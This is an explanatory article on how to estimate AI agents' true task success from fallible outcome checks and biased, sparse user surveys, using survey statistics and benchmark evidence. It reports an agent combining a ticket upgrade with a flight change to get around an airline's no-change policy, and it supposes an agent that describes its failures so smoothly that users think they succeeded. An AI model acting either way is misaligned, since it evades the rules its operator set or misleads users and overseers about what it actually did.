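Some of the checks are wrong. Princeton HAL, a project that compares agents, warns in *τ-bench (airline, original)* that 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks have known faults, such as incorrect answer keys. *SABER* (2025) reports that such faults lower the scores of good models, and offers a corrected version of the benchmark. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5's score on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed the grading and gave the model a less restrictive harness. One grading fault was marking 96.12 as wrong because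 the answer key had 96.124991.

A harder problem arises when the check works as intended but the customer and the company want different things. In one airline task from τ²-bench, a distressed customer wants to move a flight booked on a basic economy ticket. The airline doesn't allow changes to those tickets, so the correct response under the check is to refuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes how the model instead found that the policy let it upgrade the ticket and then change the flights. The customer would pay more but get the new dates. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

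Anthropic calls the solution legitimate, but an airline that wanted to stop people changing cheap tickets might call it a loophole. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) reports that the written policy doesn't settle whether an agent may combine the two steps. Seven of the 50 airline tasks had gaps of this kind, where several actions were defensible but the check accepted only one. GPT-5 passed 32% of its attempts at those seven and 64.5% at the rest. None of the 114 retail tasks had such gaps, because the shop's software blocked the doubtful actions. The makers of a later version, τ³-bench, revised all seven tasks but did not change the policy. For two tasks that depend on upgrading a ticket first, they allowed the workaround in one and ruled it out in the other.

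These gaps affect GAUGE, which used the same airline tasks, but probably not enough to explain its result. If the panel's 65 airline transcripts were spread evenly over the 50 tasks, only about nine came from the seven tasks Cao identified.

Correct refusals may matter more. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. Many airline customers ask for something the policy forbids, so the right outcome is an unchanged database. In some conversations, Zhou and colleagues' participants reported that the agent had refused their request because of a policy and had explained this clearly. Of those conversations, 81% passed the check, even though the customers didn't get what they asked for.

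This could help explain an odd result in GAUGE. The panel gave low marks to three of the four broken versions, which nearly always failed, and that should have made the correlation between satisfaction and success positive. It was slightly negative, so among the working versions the panel probably preferred conversations in which the agent had failed. This could happen if the agent failed some tasks by giving customers things that the airline's rules forbid, and succeeded at others by politely refusing. Bodhwani and colleagues don't test this explanation. If it is right, part of the gap they found arises because customers want things the company doesn't allow, rather than because they are mistaken about what happened.

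Supporters of outcome checks reasonably reply that a company can't count an agent as successful for refunding everyone who asks, and needs to know whether the agent followed its rules. A written check can also be inspected and corrected. Cao found seven doubtful tasks by reading the policy, but nobody can audit the reasons behind a customer's rating of 4 out of 5. However, such a check measures whether the agent followed the company's policy, not whether users got what they needed. A company that wants to know both would have to count correct refusals separately from completed requests.

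Even when no policy blocks the task, the check can fail to measure what the user asked for. Li and colleagues gave agents the same tasks twice, once in the benchmark's wording and once in a simulated user's, and examined the runs that scored lower with the user's wording. In 11.2% of those runs, the user had asked the agent to stop early, for example to show a draft before sending it. The agent did so, and the check marked the task as failed because nothing had been sent. One of these simulated users, who had wanted to confirm a fixed price before an offer went out, rated the agent 5 out of 5.

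## The view that biased answers can be corrected

On the third view, a company can correct for the bias in users' answers if it can measure how often users say "yes" after a failure and how the many who don't answer affect the results. Researchers use the same approach with imperfect medical tests. A test that misses some infections and wrongly flags some healthy people can still show how common a disease is, as long as researchers know how often it makes each mistake.

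*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a health study in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had been positive for 94.1% of people with HIV and negative for 96.9% of people without it. At those rates, more than half of the 12 positives were probably false, and the corrected estimate of HIV prevalence is 2.4%.

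### Mistaken answers

To correct a survey in this way, a company needs to know two things about its users. Sensitivity is the share of successful tasks that users report as successes, and specificity is the share of failed tasks that they report as failures. Every "yes" comes either from a success that the user recognized or from a failure that the user took for a success, so

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

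Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

reported rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978.

The company with 500 answers had a reported success rate of 85%. If its users recognize 95% of successes and 50% of failures, the true rate among these 500 tasks is 0.35 / 0.45, or 77.8%. If they recognize only 30% of failures, it is 0.15 / 0.25, or 60%. At a true rate of 60%, the 300 successes produce 285 "yes" answers and the 200 failures produce another 140. The total is 425, which matches the reported 85%.

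| Specificity (sensitivity 95%) | True rate when 85% say "yes" | Change in the estimate if the reported rate rises by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.6% | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 77.8% | 2.2 points |
| 30% | 60.0% | 4.0 points |
| 20% | 33.3% | 6.7 points |

When specificity is 70%, failures reported as successes and successes reported as failures almost cancel out, so the survey result is nearly right. As specificity falls, the same reported success rate of 85% implies a much lower true rate, and small errors in the inputs change the estimate more.

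The denominator of the formula, known as Youden's J, is the gap between how often users say "yes" after a success and how often they say it after a failure. When this gap is small, real improvements have little effect on the survey result. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, an agent that always failed would score 50% and a perfect one would score 95%, so ten extra points of task success would add only 4.5 points to the survey result.

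Biased answers can't be corrected if users are equally likely to report satisfaction after a success and after a failure. The panel recruited by Bodhwani and colleagues came very close to this, reporting satisfaction with 27% of the successful conversations and 27% of the failed ones. If that pattern held generally, an agent that always failed would get the same score as one that always succeeded.

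The formula can also give impossible results. If a company assumes that its users recognize 80% of successes and 50% of failures, the formula corrects a reported success rate of 85% to 117%. This means that the assumed error rates are wrong for these users or that the sample is too small. A company unsure of the error rates can try a range of them, as Edwards and colleagues suggest. If users recognize between 90% and 100% of successes and between 30% and 60% of failures, a reported rate of 85% is compatible with a true rate between 50% and 90%.

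### How many checks the correction needs

A company can learn its users' error rates only by checking some outcomes itself, and a few checks leave a lot of uncertainty. In the HIV example, the standard error of the corrected 2.4% is 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to nearly 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

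Suppose the company picks 200 other answered tasks at random, looks up the outcomes, and finds a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 30%. The formula then gives an estimated true rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 22 points either way. If the company instead ignored the survey and counted the successes among those 200 tasks, the margin would be about 7 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the correction is worth using with language models that judge answers, another cheap but fallible source. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, a corrected estimate based on unlimited model verdicts beats a simple count of the human-checked cases only if both exceed about 85%, and at that level only if the true rate is close to one half. None of the seven models they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena,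 where people vote for the better of two answers, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Users who miss half of all failures are far below that standard. With such users, the formula saves work only if the company measures the error rates once and reuses them, instead of checking outcomes every month or for every new agent.

### Missing answers

The 77.8% applies only to the 500 tasks whose users answered. Researchers usually extend a survey result to everyone by weighting, which counts answers more heavily when they come from groups that seldom reply.

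Suppose the company's records show that 4,000 of its 10,000 conversations were short and 6,000 were long. Users answered the survey after 400 of the short ones, with 360 saying "yes", and after 100 of the long ones, with 65 saying "yes". Each answer after a short conversation stands for 10 conversations, and each answer after a long one stands for 60. If all users had answered, the estimated number of "yes" answers would be 360 × 10 + 65 × 60 = 7,500, so the rate falls from 85% to 75%. In general, each answer is weighted by one divided by the probability that a user in that group replies. The margin of error grows from about 3 points to almost 6, because the 100 answers after long conversations now carry 60% of the weight.

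Weighting removes nonresponse bias only if, within each group, users who would say "yes" are as likely to reply as users who would say "no". If people close the window without answering when a long conversation ends badly, the 65% is too high for that group, and giving the group more weight doesn't correct the figure. *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* points out that nobody can test the assumption of equal reply rates with respondents' data alone.

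The company can apply both corrections, first weighting the answers and then using the formula. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, the weighted 75% becomes 55.6%. Edwards and colleagues also combined the two, using weights to account for the 19 of 244 participants who had refused the HIV test. They based the weights on age, education, drinking and whether participants reported exchanging sex for cash. This moved the estimate only from 2.4% to 2.5%, since just 8% of participants were missing. They warn that if error rates differ between the groups used for weighting, each group needs its own error rates. People who have just spent an hour with an agent may well be better or worse at spotting a failure than people who spent two minutes.

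### Following up a sample of silent users

A company can also go and ask some of the silent users. In 1946 the statisticians Hansen and Hurwitz, in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (reprinted 2004), proposed sending everyone a cheap questionnaire by post, and then choosing a random sample of those who didn't reply and making a much greater effort to reach them. Dansawad (2025) gives the estimator, which in words is

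share who replied × their average + share who did not × average of the followed-up sample

Suppose the company picks 200 of its 9,500 silent users at random and phones them until all have answered, and 110 of them (55%) say "yes". The estimate for all users is 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.55, or 56.5%, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. The company learns far more from these calls than from the 500 original answers, which alone could only place the figure between 4.25% and 99.25%.

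Some people will not answer the phone either. If the company reaches 180 of the 200 and 99 say "yes", the other 20 could all have said "yes" or all have said "no", so the overall share of "yes" answers is between 51.3% and 60.8%, before sampling error. That range is still narrow, but only because the company reached nearly everyone in the sample.

A high response rate is possible with enough effort. *A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* describes a survey that had response rates of 27% and 39% in two states. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,300 people who had not replied, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from more than 90%. According to NORC, which runs the General Social Survey in the United States, the Census Bureau also uses this method for its American Community Survey. The Bureau tries to reach households by post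 and then by telephone before selecting a subsample of those that still haven't replied.

The follow-up sample has to be random. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018) warn in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* that staff who follow up with every nonrespondent may concentrate on "quick wins", people much like those who have already replied. This raises the response rate but provides little information about the people who still haven't replied.

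A follow-up call removes nonresponse bias, but it still collects an opinion. Unlike in a survey at the end of the chat, the customer may know by the time of the call whether the refund arrived. The company should then ask some of the original respondents the same question after a similar delay, or it will be combining two different measures.

### Prediction-powered inference

When accurate labels are expensive, a company can check a few tasks and have software guess the rest. If it treats the guesses as facts, it inherits their errors, and if it ignores them it may have very little data. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced as a general method, uses the labelled cases to measure how far off the guesses are on average and then subtracts that error. For an average or a percentage, the estimate is

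θ = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

The first term is the average prediction f over the N unlabelled cases. The second is the average difference between the prediction and the true label Y over the n labelled cases. Survey statisticians have long known a version of this estimator as the "difference estimator". The estimator gives valid results even if the predictions are poor, but the labelled and unlabelled cases must come from the same population.

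The result depends entirely on what the labels are. Suppose they are users' own answers, and a model predicts that 82% of the users who didn't answer would have said "yes". Among the 500 who did answer, the model predicted 87% and the real figure was 85%, so subtracting the 2-point error gives a corrected estimate of 80%. This estimates how many users would say "yes". If a customer believes an agent's false claim that a refund is on its way, a perfect model will predict "yes", and the estimate will count the task as a success. The same limit applies to the PULSE study by Chen and colleagues, which used star ratings as labels.

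The correction also requires both groups to come from the same population, which may not hold when users choose whether to answer. The company learns the 2-point correction from people who replied, and it may not apply to people who didn't.

Now suppose the labels are outcome checks. The company checks what happened in 400 of its 10,000 tasks, chosen at random, and finds that 264 (66%) succeeded. A language model also judges all 10,000 conversations. It rates 320 of the 400 checked tasks (80%) as successful, which is 14 percentage points too high, and 78% of the other 9,600. Subtracting the 14 points from 78% gives an estimated success rate of 64%.

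The gain in precision depends on how often the judge is right about individual tasks. Say it accepted 64 of the failures and rejected 8 of the successes. The 95% interval is

θ ± 1.96 √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

which here gives a margin of 4.0 points, compared with 4.6 for the 400 checks alone. To get the same precision without the judge, the company would have to check about 540 tasks. That saving is modest, but it comes from a judge that accepted nearly half the failures it saw.

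The company can still include users' answers among the inputs to the prediction, along with the length of the conversation and whether the user replied (most didn't). If the answers help predict success, the interval gets narrower. Poor predictions can make the original method less precise than the checks alone, but *PPI++* (2023) refines the method by giving predictions less weight when they are of little use.

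### Carrying error rates from one agent to another

A company that compares several agents, or updates one every few weeks, can measure its users' error rates once and reuse them in the Rogan-Gladen formula if those rates are constant across agents and versions. Lee and colleagues show that the formula stays accurate when the success rate differs between the checked cases and the new ones, for example because the tasks get harder, while prediction-powered inference with the old labels becomes biased.

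The trouble starts when the error rates themselves change. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the resulting bias for language-model judges, and the algebra is the same for users. If T is the true success rate of the new agent, the corrected figure is off by

[T × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − T) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / (old sensitivity + old specificity − 1)

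Suppose the old agent succeeds 70% of the time, and its users recognize 95% of successes and 50% of failures. Its reported success rate is 81.5%, which the formula correctly turns back into 70%. The new agent succeeds 60% of the time but describes its failures so smoothly that users recognize 30% of them. Its reported rate is 85%. Using the old error rates, the company adjusts this to 77.8% and so replaces the better agent with the worse one.

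Correcting a model judge's verdicts has also made a comparison worse on real data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. One judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The shared correction increased the error because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (J of about 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen's). Prediction-powered estimates with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, and most of their intervals did not contain the true value.

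Error rates may also depend on the kind of work an agent does. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, which compares expert labels with automatic verdicts on web agents. Three automatic judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Long runs probably differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause, but an agent that takes more steps would still get a corrected score that is too low.

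In their own simulation of four agents, the formula with a single set of error rates was wrong by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. The data were partly artificial, so the size of the error is weak evidence about any real product. But the simulation used the exact average error rates, so having too few checks did not cause the failure.

Researchers who use the formula often have to assume that error rates stay constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. These include pairs from two human reviewers, but the set used to measure the model's errors contained no such pairs. The paper calls the transfer of error rates "a plausible but untested assumption". Corrections can fail to carry over, as Bodhwani and colleagues found with customers' personalities.

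### Random audits

One remedy is to keep testing the correction. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) adjust scores that are cheap to collect so that they match a small set of trusted labels, then use a few fresh labels from each system to check whether the adjustment still holds. On 4,961 chatbot prompts answered by five systems, with trusted labels for 5% of the data, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 99% of the time. One deliberately adversarial system failed the check, so the method does not give an estimate of its absolute score.

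Ameur and colleagues recommend going further by checking a random sample of every agent's own tasks. In another of their simulations, with 48 kinds of task, a correction based on 4,800 labels from elsewhere still had an average error of 7.7 points. Checking a random 12% of the agent's own tasks reduced the error to about 2 points.

The company can check some kinds of task more often than others. For example, it could check 20% of long conversations and 2% of short ones, then count each checked long conversation as 5 and each short one as 50. The arithmetic is the same as for weighting survey answers, but here the company sets the probabilities itself and knows them exactly, whereas it can only guess why users reply. The audit still requires that every task has some chance of being selected and that the checks are correct. If the checks count polite refusals as successes, the estimated success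 rate will be too high.

A dashboard creates a further problem because managers check it often and may act as soon as the numbers seem decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 tasks and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every task. In only 53.5% of the audits did the interval contain the true rate every time. Intervals designed for continuous monitoring did so in 99.5%, but they were wider and are valid only if the agent doesn't change during the audit.

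Model judges can reduce the number of checks, but not for every kind of task. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests when a judge can safely replace outcome labels. On one set of programming tasks, the outcome depended on hidden tests that were missing from the record the judges read, and no judge, however capable, could replace the labels. Similarly, a judge that reads only a support chat would miss a refund that the bank rejects two days later.

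### What the evidence has to bear out

A company that regularly checks a random sample of outcomes can estimate task success without assuming much about its users. But many companies have only the survey and perhaps some old checks. If 85% of survey answers are "yes", they have to make three assumptions to estimate the success rate for all 10,000 tasks.

- **Recorded variables explain who stays silent.** Among users with the same kind of task and the same length of conversation, those who ignored the survey would have answered much like those who filled it in.
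- **The company knows its users' error rates.** It has checked enough outcomes to say how often users recognize a success and, above all, how often they recognize a failure.
- **The error rates stay the same across agents and over time.** An update that makes an agent more convincing about work it hasn't done would lower specificity, and a company still using last quarter's figure would record the change as an improvement.

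## Who answers and who stays silent

Silence biases a reported success rate if the outcome of the task affects whether the user answers. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of 10,000 tasks, and every user who fills in the survey reports the outcome correctly. If 6% of users with successful tasks answer and 3% of those with failed tasks do, the survey gets 420 answers from the first group and 90 from the second. It shows 82.4% success, which is 12 points too high. If the two response rates are swapped, the survey gets 210 and 180 answers and shows 53.8% success, which is 16 points too low. The overall response rate is low in both cases (5.1% and 3.9%).

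Survey statisticians write the error as

bias ≈ covariance of response probability and outcome / mean response probability

The covariance measures how closely the outcome and the chance of responding go together. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the success rate times the failure rate times the difference between the two response rates. In the first case, that is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.03, or 0.0063. Dividing by the mean response probability of 0.051 gives 0.124, so the survey is off by 12.4 percentage points.

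The bias depends on the ratio between the two response rates, not on their level. If 60% of users who had a success answered and 30% of users who had a failure did, more than half of all users would reply, and the survey would still show 82.4%. If 5% of each group answered, it would show the true rate of 70%, give or take sampling error.

The effect is easiest to see in odds. The agent has 7 successes for every 3 failures. When users with successes are twice as likely to answer, the survey has 14 for every 3, which is 82.4%. The same arithmetic also works backwards. The company that heard "yes" from 85% of the 5% who answered can ask what all its users would have said:

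| Chance that a "yes" user answers, compared with a "no" user | Share of all users who would say "yes" |
|---|---|
| Four times as high | 58.6% |
| Twice as high | 73.9% |
| The same | 85% |
| Half as high | 91.9% |
| A quarter as high | 95.8% |

The worst-case range for this company, 4.25% to 99.25%, allows for every silent user having the same opinion. If the company can show that neither group is more than twice as likely to answer as the other, the range shrinks to between 73.9% and 91.9%. The evidence for that limit has to come from outside the survey.

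### Response rates are a poor guide to bias

In *Nonresponse Rates and Nonresponse Bias in Household Surveys* (2006), the survey methodologist Robert Groves tested how well response rates predict bias. He compared 235 estimates from 30 studies in which researchers had some way of learning about the people who didn't answer. The nonresponse rate explained only about 11% of the variation in the size of the bias. *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) extended the work to 959 estimates from 59 studies. Some of those studies matched the sample to administrative records, and others followed up people who had at first refused. Much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey, which the survey's response rate can't explain.

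These surveys show that a company can't work out the bias from the response rate alone. Their response rates were generally far above the 5% in the company's example, so the results don't show that 5% is safe.

Pew Research Center found the same pattern in American telephone polls with low response rates. The polls overstated the share of adults who had taken part in a sports or recreation organization in the past year by about 16 points, but showed no such bias on party allegiance or religious affiliation. People who join clubs and volunteer are probably also more willing to answer a telephone poll. Nonresponse could likewise bias an agent's reported success rate or have little effect on it, depending on whether success changes users' willingness to answer.

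The direction of the error can change even for a single question in a single country. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the official COVID-19 vaccination rate for people aged 18 to 59. The errors ranged from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 too high. Twenty-four surveys were significantly too high and five significantly too low, and seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated the rate. Nonresponse may not be the only cause, since the surveys may also have missed some groups altogether or collected some false answers.

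The National Academies warn that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people to respond may increase the bias of some estimates. In the first example above, suppose a reminder raises the response rate to 10% among users with successes but only to 4% among those with failures. The overall response rate rises from 5.1% to 8.2%, but the success rate measured by the survey rises from 82.4% to 85.4%, further from the true rate.

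### Why people answer

According to *Toward a Benefit-Cost Theory of Survey Participation*, people take part when they judge that the benefits outweigh the costs. Groves, Singer and Corning had earlier proposed a more detailed account in *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (2000), in which different people care about different features of a request, such as the topic, the payment, the length or the organization asking. A feature's leverage is how much it matters to a person, and its salience is how prominent the request makes it. A person who cares about the topic may agree to a survey that mentions it in the first line but ignore the same survey if it opens by offering a gift card.

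The theory also predicts when nonresponse will distort the results. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, by Groves, Presser and Dipko, sets out three hypotheses: people cooperate more readily when the topic interests them, payment reduces this difference, and nonresponse causes error when the topic is a factor in the decision to take part. A telephone poll about many subjects partly avoids this problem because most of its questions have little to do with why someone answered. A survey given after a task lacks this protection because its only subject is the one the company wants to measure.

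Groves's 2006 paper distinguishes two ways that survey response can become linked to outcome, and whether weighting works depends on which one applies. In the first, response and outcome have a common cause. For example, a long conversation may make failure more likely and also leave the user too tired to fill in a survey. Weighting the answers by conversation length removes this bias. In the second, the outcome directly affects the decision to answer, as when a customer sees that the agent got the refund wrong and goes straight to the phone line. Weighting by length doesn't remove this bias.

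It is still unclear which way the bias runs for agents. A customer whose refund went wrong may answer the survey to complain, but may also have left before it appeared or see no point in helping a company that hasn't helped them. A pleased customer has less to say but may tap five stars because it takes a second. If the company requires a comment, answering takes more effort, and those who still answer are likely to be the ones with strong feelings.

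### Large biased samples

A company with millions of users may hope that the number of answers makes up for who gives them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it doesn't. For any set of answers, however the researcher came by them, the error in the average is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answered, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, and ρ is the correlation between the outcome and whether a person answered, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. This is the covariance formula again, but it uses whether each person actually answered instead of the probability that they would. It is therefore an identity that holds for any data, as long as the answers are accurate.

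When researchers draw a random sample, ρ, the correlation between whether people answer and what their answer would be, is close to zero and gets closer as the population grows. When people choose whether to answer, ρ may not be close to zero, however large the population. Using a large study of the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as answers from a random sample of about 400.

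Even a correlation of −0.005 can do harm. If about half of voters support a candidate, it means that roughly 0.95% of supporters answer, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. This makes the estimate 2.5 points too low, while the usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers is less than 0.1 points. Meng warns that more data makes people more confident in wrong estimates like this one.

In the agent example, where 6% and 3% of users answered, ρ is about 0.06. The company's 510 answers are therefore about as accurate a measure as 14 answers from users picked at random. With a million tasks and 51,000 answers, the survey would still show about 82.4% and would still be about as accurate as 14 random answers.

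Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, could test this on a real outcome because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting first doses of COVID-19 vaccine. They compared its count with three surveys:

| Survey | Answers | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
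| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points too high |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 per survey | About 4 points too high |

In April, the Facebook survey estimated the vaccination rate only as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have. The Axios-Ipsos survey's 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure 10 out of 11 times. Its organizers had recruited people by mail from a list of addresses and given internet access to those who had none.

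The surveys can also be used to test the assumption that recorded variables explain who stays silent. The Facebook survey weighted its answers by age and gender but not by education, and people without a college degree were still underrepresented by nearly 20 points. Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender. Its overestimate rose by one point, to two points, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high in the same period. The small Axios-Ipsos survey was accurate mostly because of how it found its respondents.

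A telephone survey in India is an even clearer case. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) examined this survey, which the polling organization CVoter ran with about 2,700 responses a week. After weighting, the sample closely matched the adult population on age, gender, education and urban-rural split, but it still overestimated vaccination by 14 percentage points on average. The survey's response rate was 55%, slightly higher than the 50% for Axios-Ipsos, whose average error over a comparable period was 1.4 points.

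Some of these errors have causes other than nonresponse. The Facebook survey could reach only people who used Facebook, and some respondents may have said they were vaccinated when they weren't. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) object that ρ becomes hard to interpret when people misreport, because it then combines the effect of who answered with the effect of wrong answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who help run the Facebook survey, agree that it overestimated vaccination. The same objection applies to surveys of agents' users, who may misjudge the outcome as well as ignore the survey.

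A company usually knows less about its silent users than these pollsters knew about the public. It can weight responses by task type, conversation length and perhaps how long someone has been a customer. The vaccine surveys suggest that weighting on a few such variables can still leave an error of ten percentage points or more.

### Buyers, guests and patients

Like an agent's users, people who rate a purchase or a doctor's visit are judging something that has just happened to them, so they are a closer comparison than people who answer a poll.

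On eBay, a buyer can leave positive, neutral or negative feedback, or none. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, found that the average seller had 99.3% positive feedback and the median seller had 100%. When they divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including unrated ones, the average was 64%. This second score was informative about quality, since buyers were more likely to return to eBay after dealing with a seller who scored well on it. If silence had been unrelated to the buyer's experience, counting it would have added only noise. Feedback on eBay was therefore biased upwards, because disappointed buyers were more likely to say nothing.

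eBay buyers have a reason for silence that an agent's users lack. The seller can see who left a complaint and may argue about it, whereas a chatbot won't.

*More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) describes an experiment in which Airbnb emailed some guests an offer of a coupon for reviewing a place that had no reviews yet. A control group got no such offer. The offer produced more reviews at every star level, but low ratings increased more than high ones, so the average rating fell. This suggests that guests who would normally have stayed silent had worse stays than those who reviewed without payment, and that ordinary Airbnb ratings are too high. Even with the coupon, five stars was still by far the most common rating.

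The coupon might have changed what people wrote as well as who wrote, perhaps by making them hurry. One check provides evidence against this. Reviews in the paid group were worded more negatively, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared reviews with the same number of stars.

Product ratings on Amazon, by contrast, pile up at five stars, with a smaller pile at one star and little in between, according to *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews* (2009) by Hu, Pavlou and Zhang. When they asked every student in a group to rate a product, the ratings clustered around the middle instead. They attribute the J shape to two causes. People who buy a product already expect to like it, and buyers with strong opinions are more likely to write a review than buyers with moderate ones.

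The average can still shift when people with strong opinions on either side are more likely to write reviews. Suppose that of 1,000 customers, 300 would give a product five stars, 350 four, 200 three, 100 two and 50 one, for an average of 3.75. If 10% of those who would give five stars or one star write a review, and 2% of the rest do, the published reviews are 30 fives, 7 fours, 4 threes, 2 twos and 5 ones, which average 4.15. The bias is upwards here because more customers are delighted than furious, and it would be downwards for a product that most people disliked.

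Patient surveys also seem to err upwards. *A Demonstration of the Impact of Response Bias on the Results of Patient Satisfaction Surveys* (Mazor, Clauser and colleagues, 2002) examined ratings of primary care doctors in an American health plan. Doctors whose patients responded at higher rates got higher ratings, which is what would happen if less satisfied patients tended not to reply. The correlation doesn't prove this, because a good doctor might inspire more patients to fill in forms of any kind. When the researchers simulated this pattern of nonresponse, satisfaction scores rose overall, and rose most for the doctors with the least satisfied patients.

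A simple calculation gives the same result. If satisfied patients are twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, a doctor who satisfies 90% of patients will appear to satisfy 94.7%, and one who satisfies 50% will appear to satisfy 66.7%. The worse doctor gains about 17 points, compared with about five for the better one.

### What is known about users of AI agents

Published response rates for AI systems are scarce and low. For example, users gave feedback on 0.6% of responses in Cider Chat and 5% of sessions in PULSE. PULSE compared rated and unrated sessions, but not on whether users got what they needed.

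No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to check task outcomes for both the users who answered a survey about a deployed agent and those who ignored it. Without one, nobody can say how large the bias is for agents in general, or whether it is upward or downward. Evidence from eBay, Airbnb and patient surveys makes an upward bias the better guess. It is only a guess because those ratings involve another person whom the rater may not want to hurt or provoke, while someone annoyed with software has no such reason to hold back.

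A company could find out without much trouble whether its own agent's users respond more often after a success. Suppose it checks the outcomes of 300 randomly chosen tasks that users rated and 300 that they didn't, and finds that 82% of the rated tasks and 69% of the unrated ones succeeded. With a 5% response rate, about 70% of all tasks succeeded. The odds of success are then about twice as high among rated tasks as among all tasks (4.6 to 1 against 2.3 to 1), so users whose tasks succeeded are about twice as likely to respond as users whose tasks failed. Users' mistakes about whether a task succeeded can't affect this check, because it doesn't use their survey answers.

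### Trends and comparisons between versions

Many companies care less about the exact success rate than about whether it is rising. A survey that gets the rate wrong can still measure the change correctly if its error stays the same. Reinhart and Tibshirani defend the Facebook survey on these grounds. They write that it was meant to detect sudden changes in symptoms and compare places, and that it could do so despite a bias as long as the bias changed slowly. Its vaccination estimates rose along with the official figures in nearly every state.

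Bradley and colleagues reply that the bias grew from a few points in January 2021 to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

The figures in Yang and colleagues suggest that both sides are partly right. Between early February and mid-May, the Facebook survey's estimate was typically off by 12.8 points for the true rate but by only 0.7 points for its weekly change. The survey estimated the weekly change as well as a random sample of about 10,000 people would, but the rate itself only as well as a random sample of 15. However, the weekly errors were mostly in the same direction, so they added up. Over the whole period, the survey's estimate rose by 56 points, while the true rate rose by 46.

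Vaccination was rising by more than three points a week, so an error of 0.7 points mattered little. A company tracking an agent's success may be looking for a gain of one or two points over a month, and a bias that drifted by 0.7 points a week could easily create a false gain of that size or hide a real one.

The bias can change even if users' response habits don't. Suppose users with successful tasks are always twice as likely to answer as users with failed ones. If the agent's true success rate rises from 70% to 90%, the rate in the survey rises from 82.4% to 94.7%, so a gain of 20 points looks like a gain of 12. Comparing odds avoids this problem here. The true odds of success go from 7:3 to 9:1 and the survey's odds from 14:3 to 18:1, and both increase by a factor of 3.9.

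A randomized comparison is the best reply to the worry about users who don't answer. When a company assigns users at random to two versions of an agent in the same weeks, both versions get the same mix of tasks and of people who like or hate surveys. If success affects the chance of answering equally in both groups, the better version will get the better score, apart from sampling error, even if the company doesn't know how strong that effect is.

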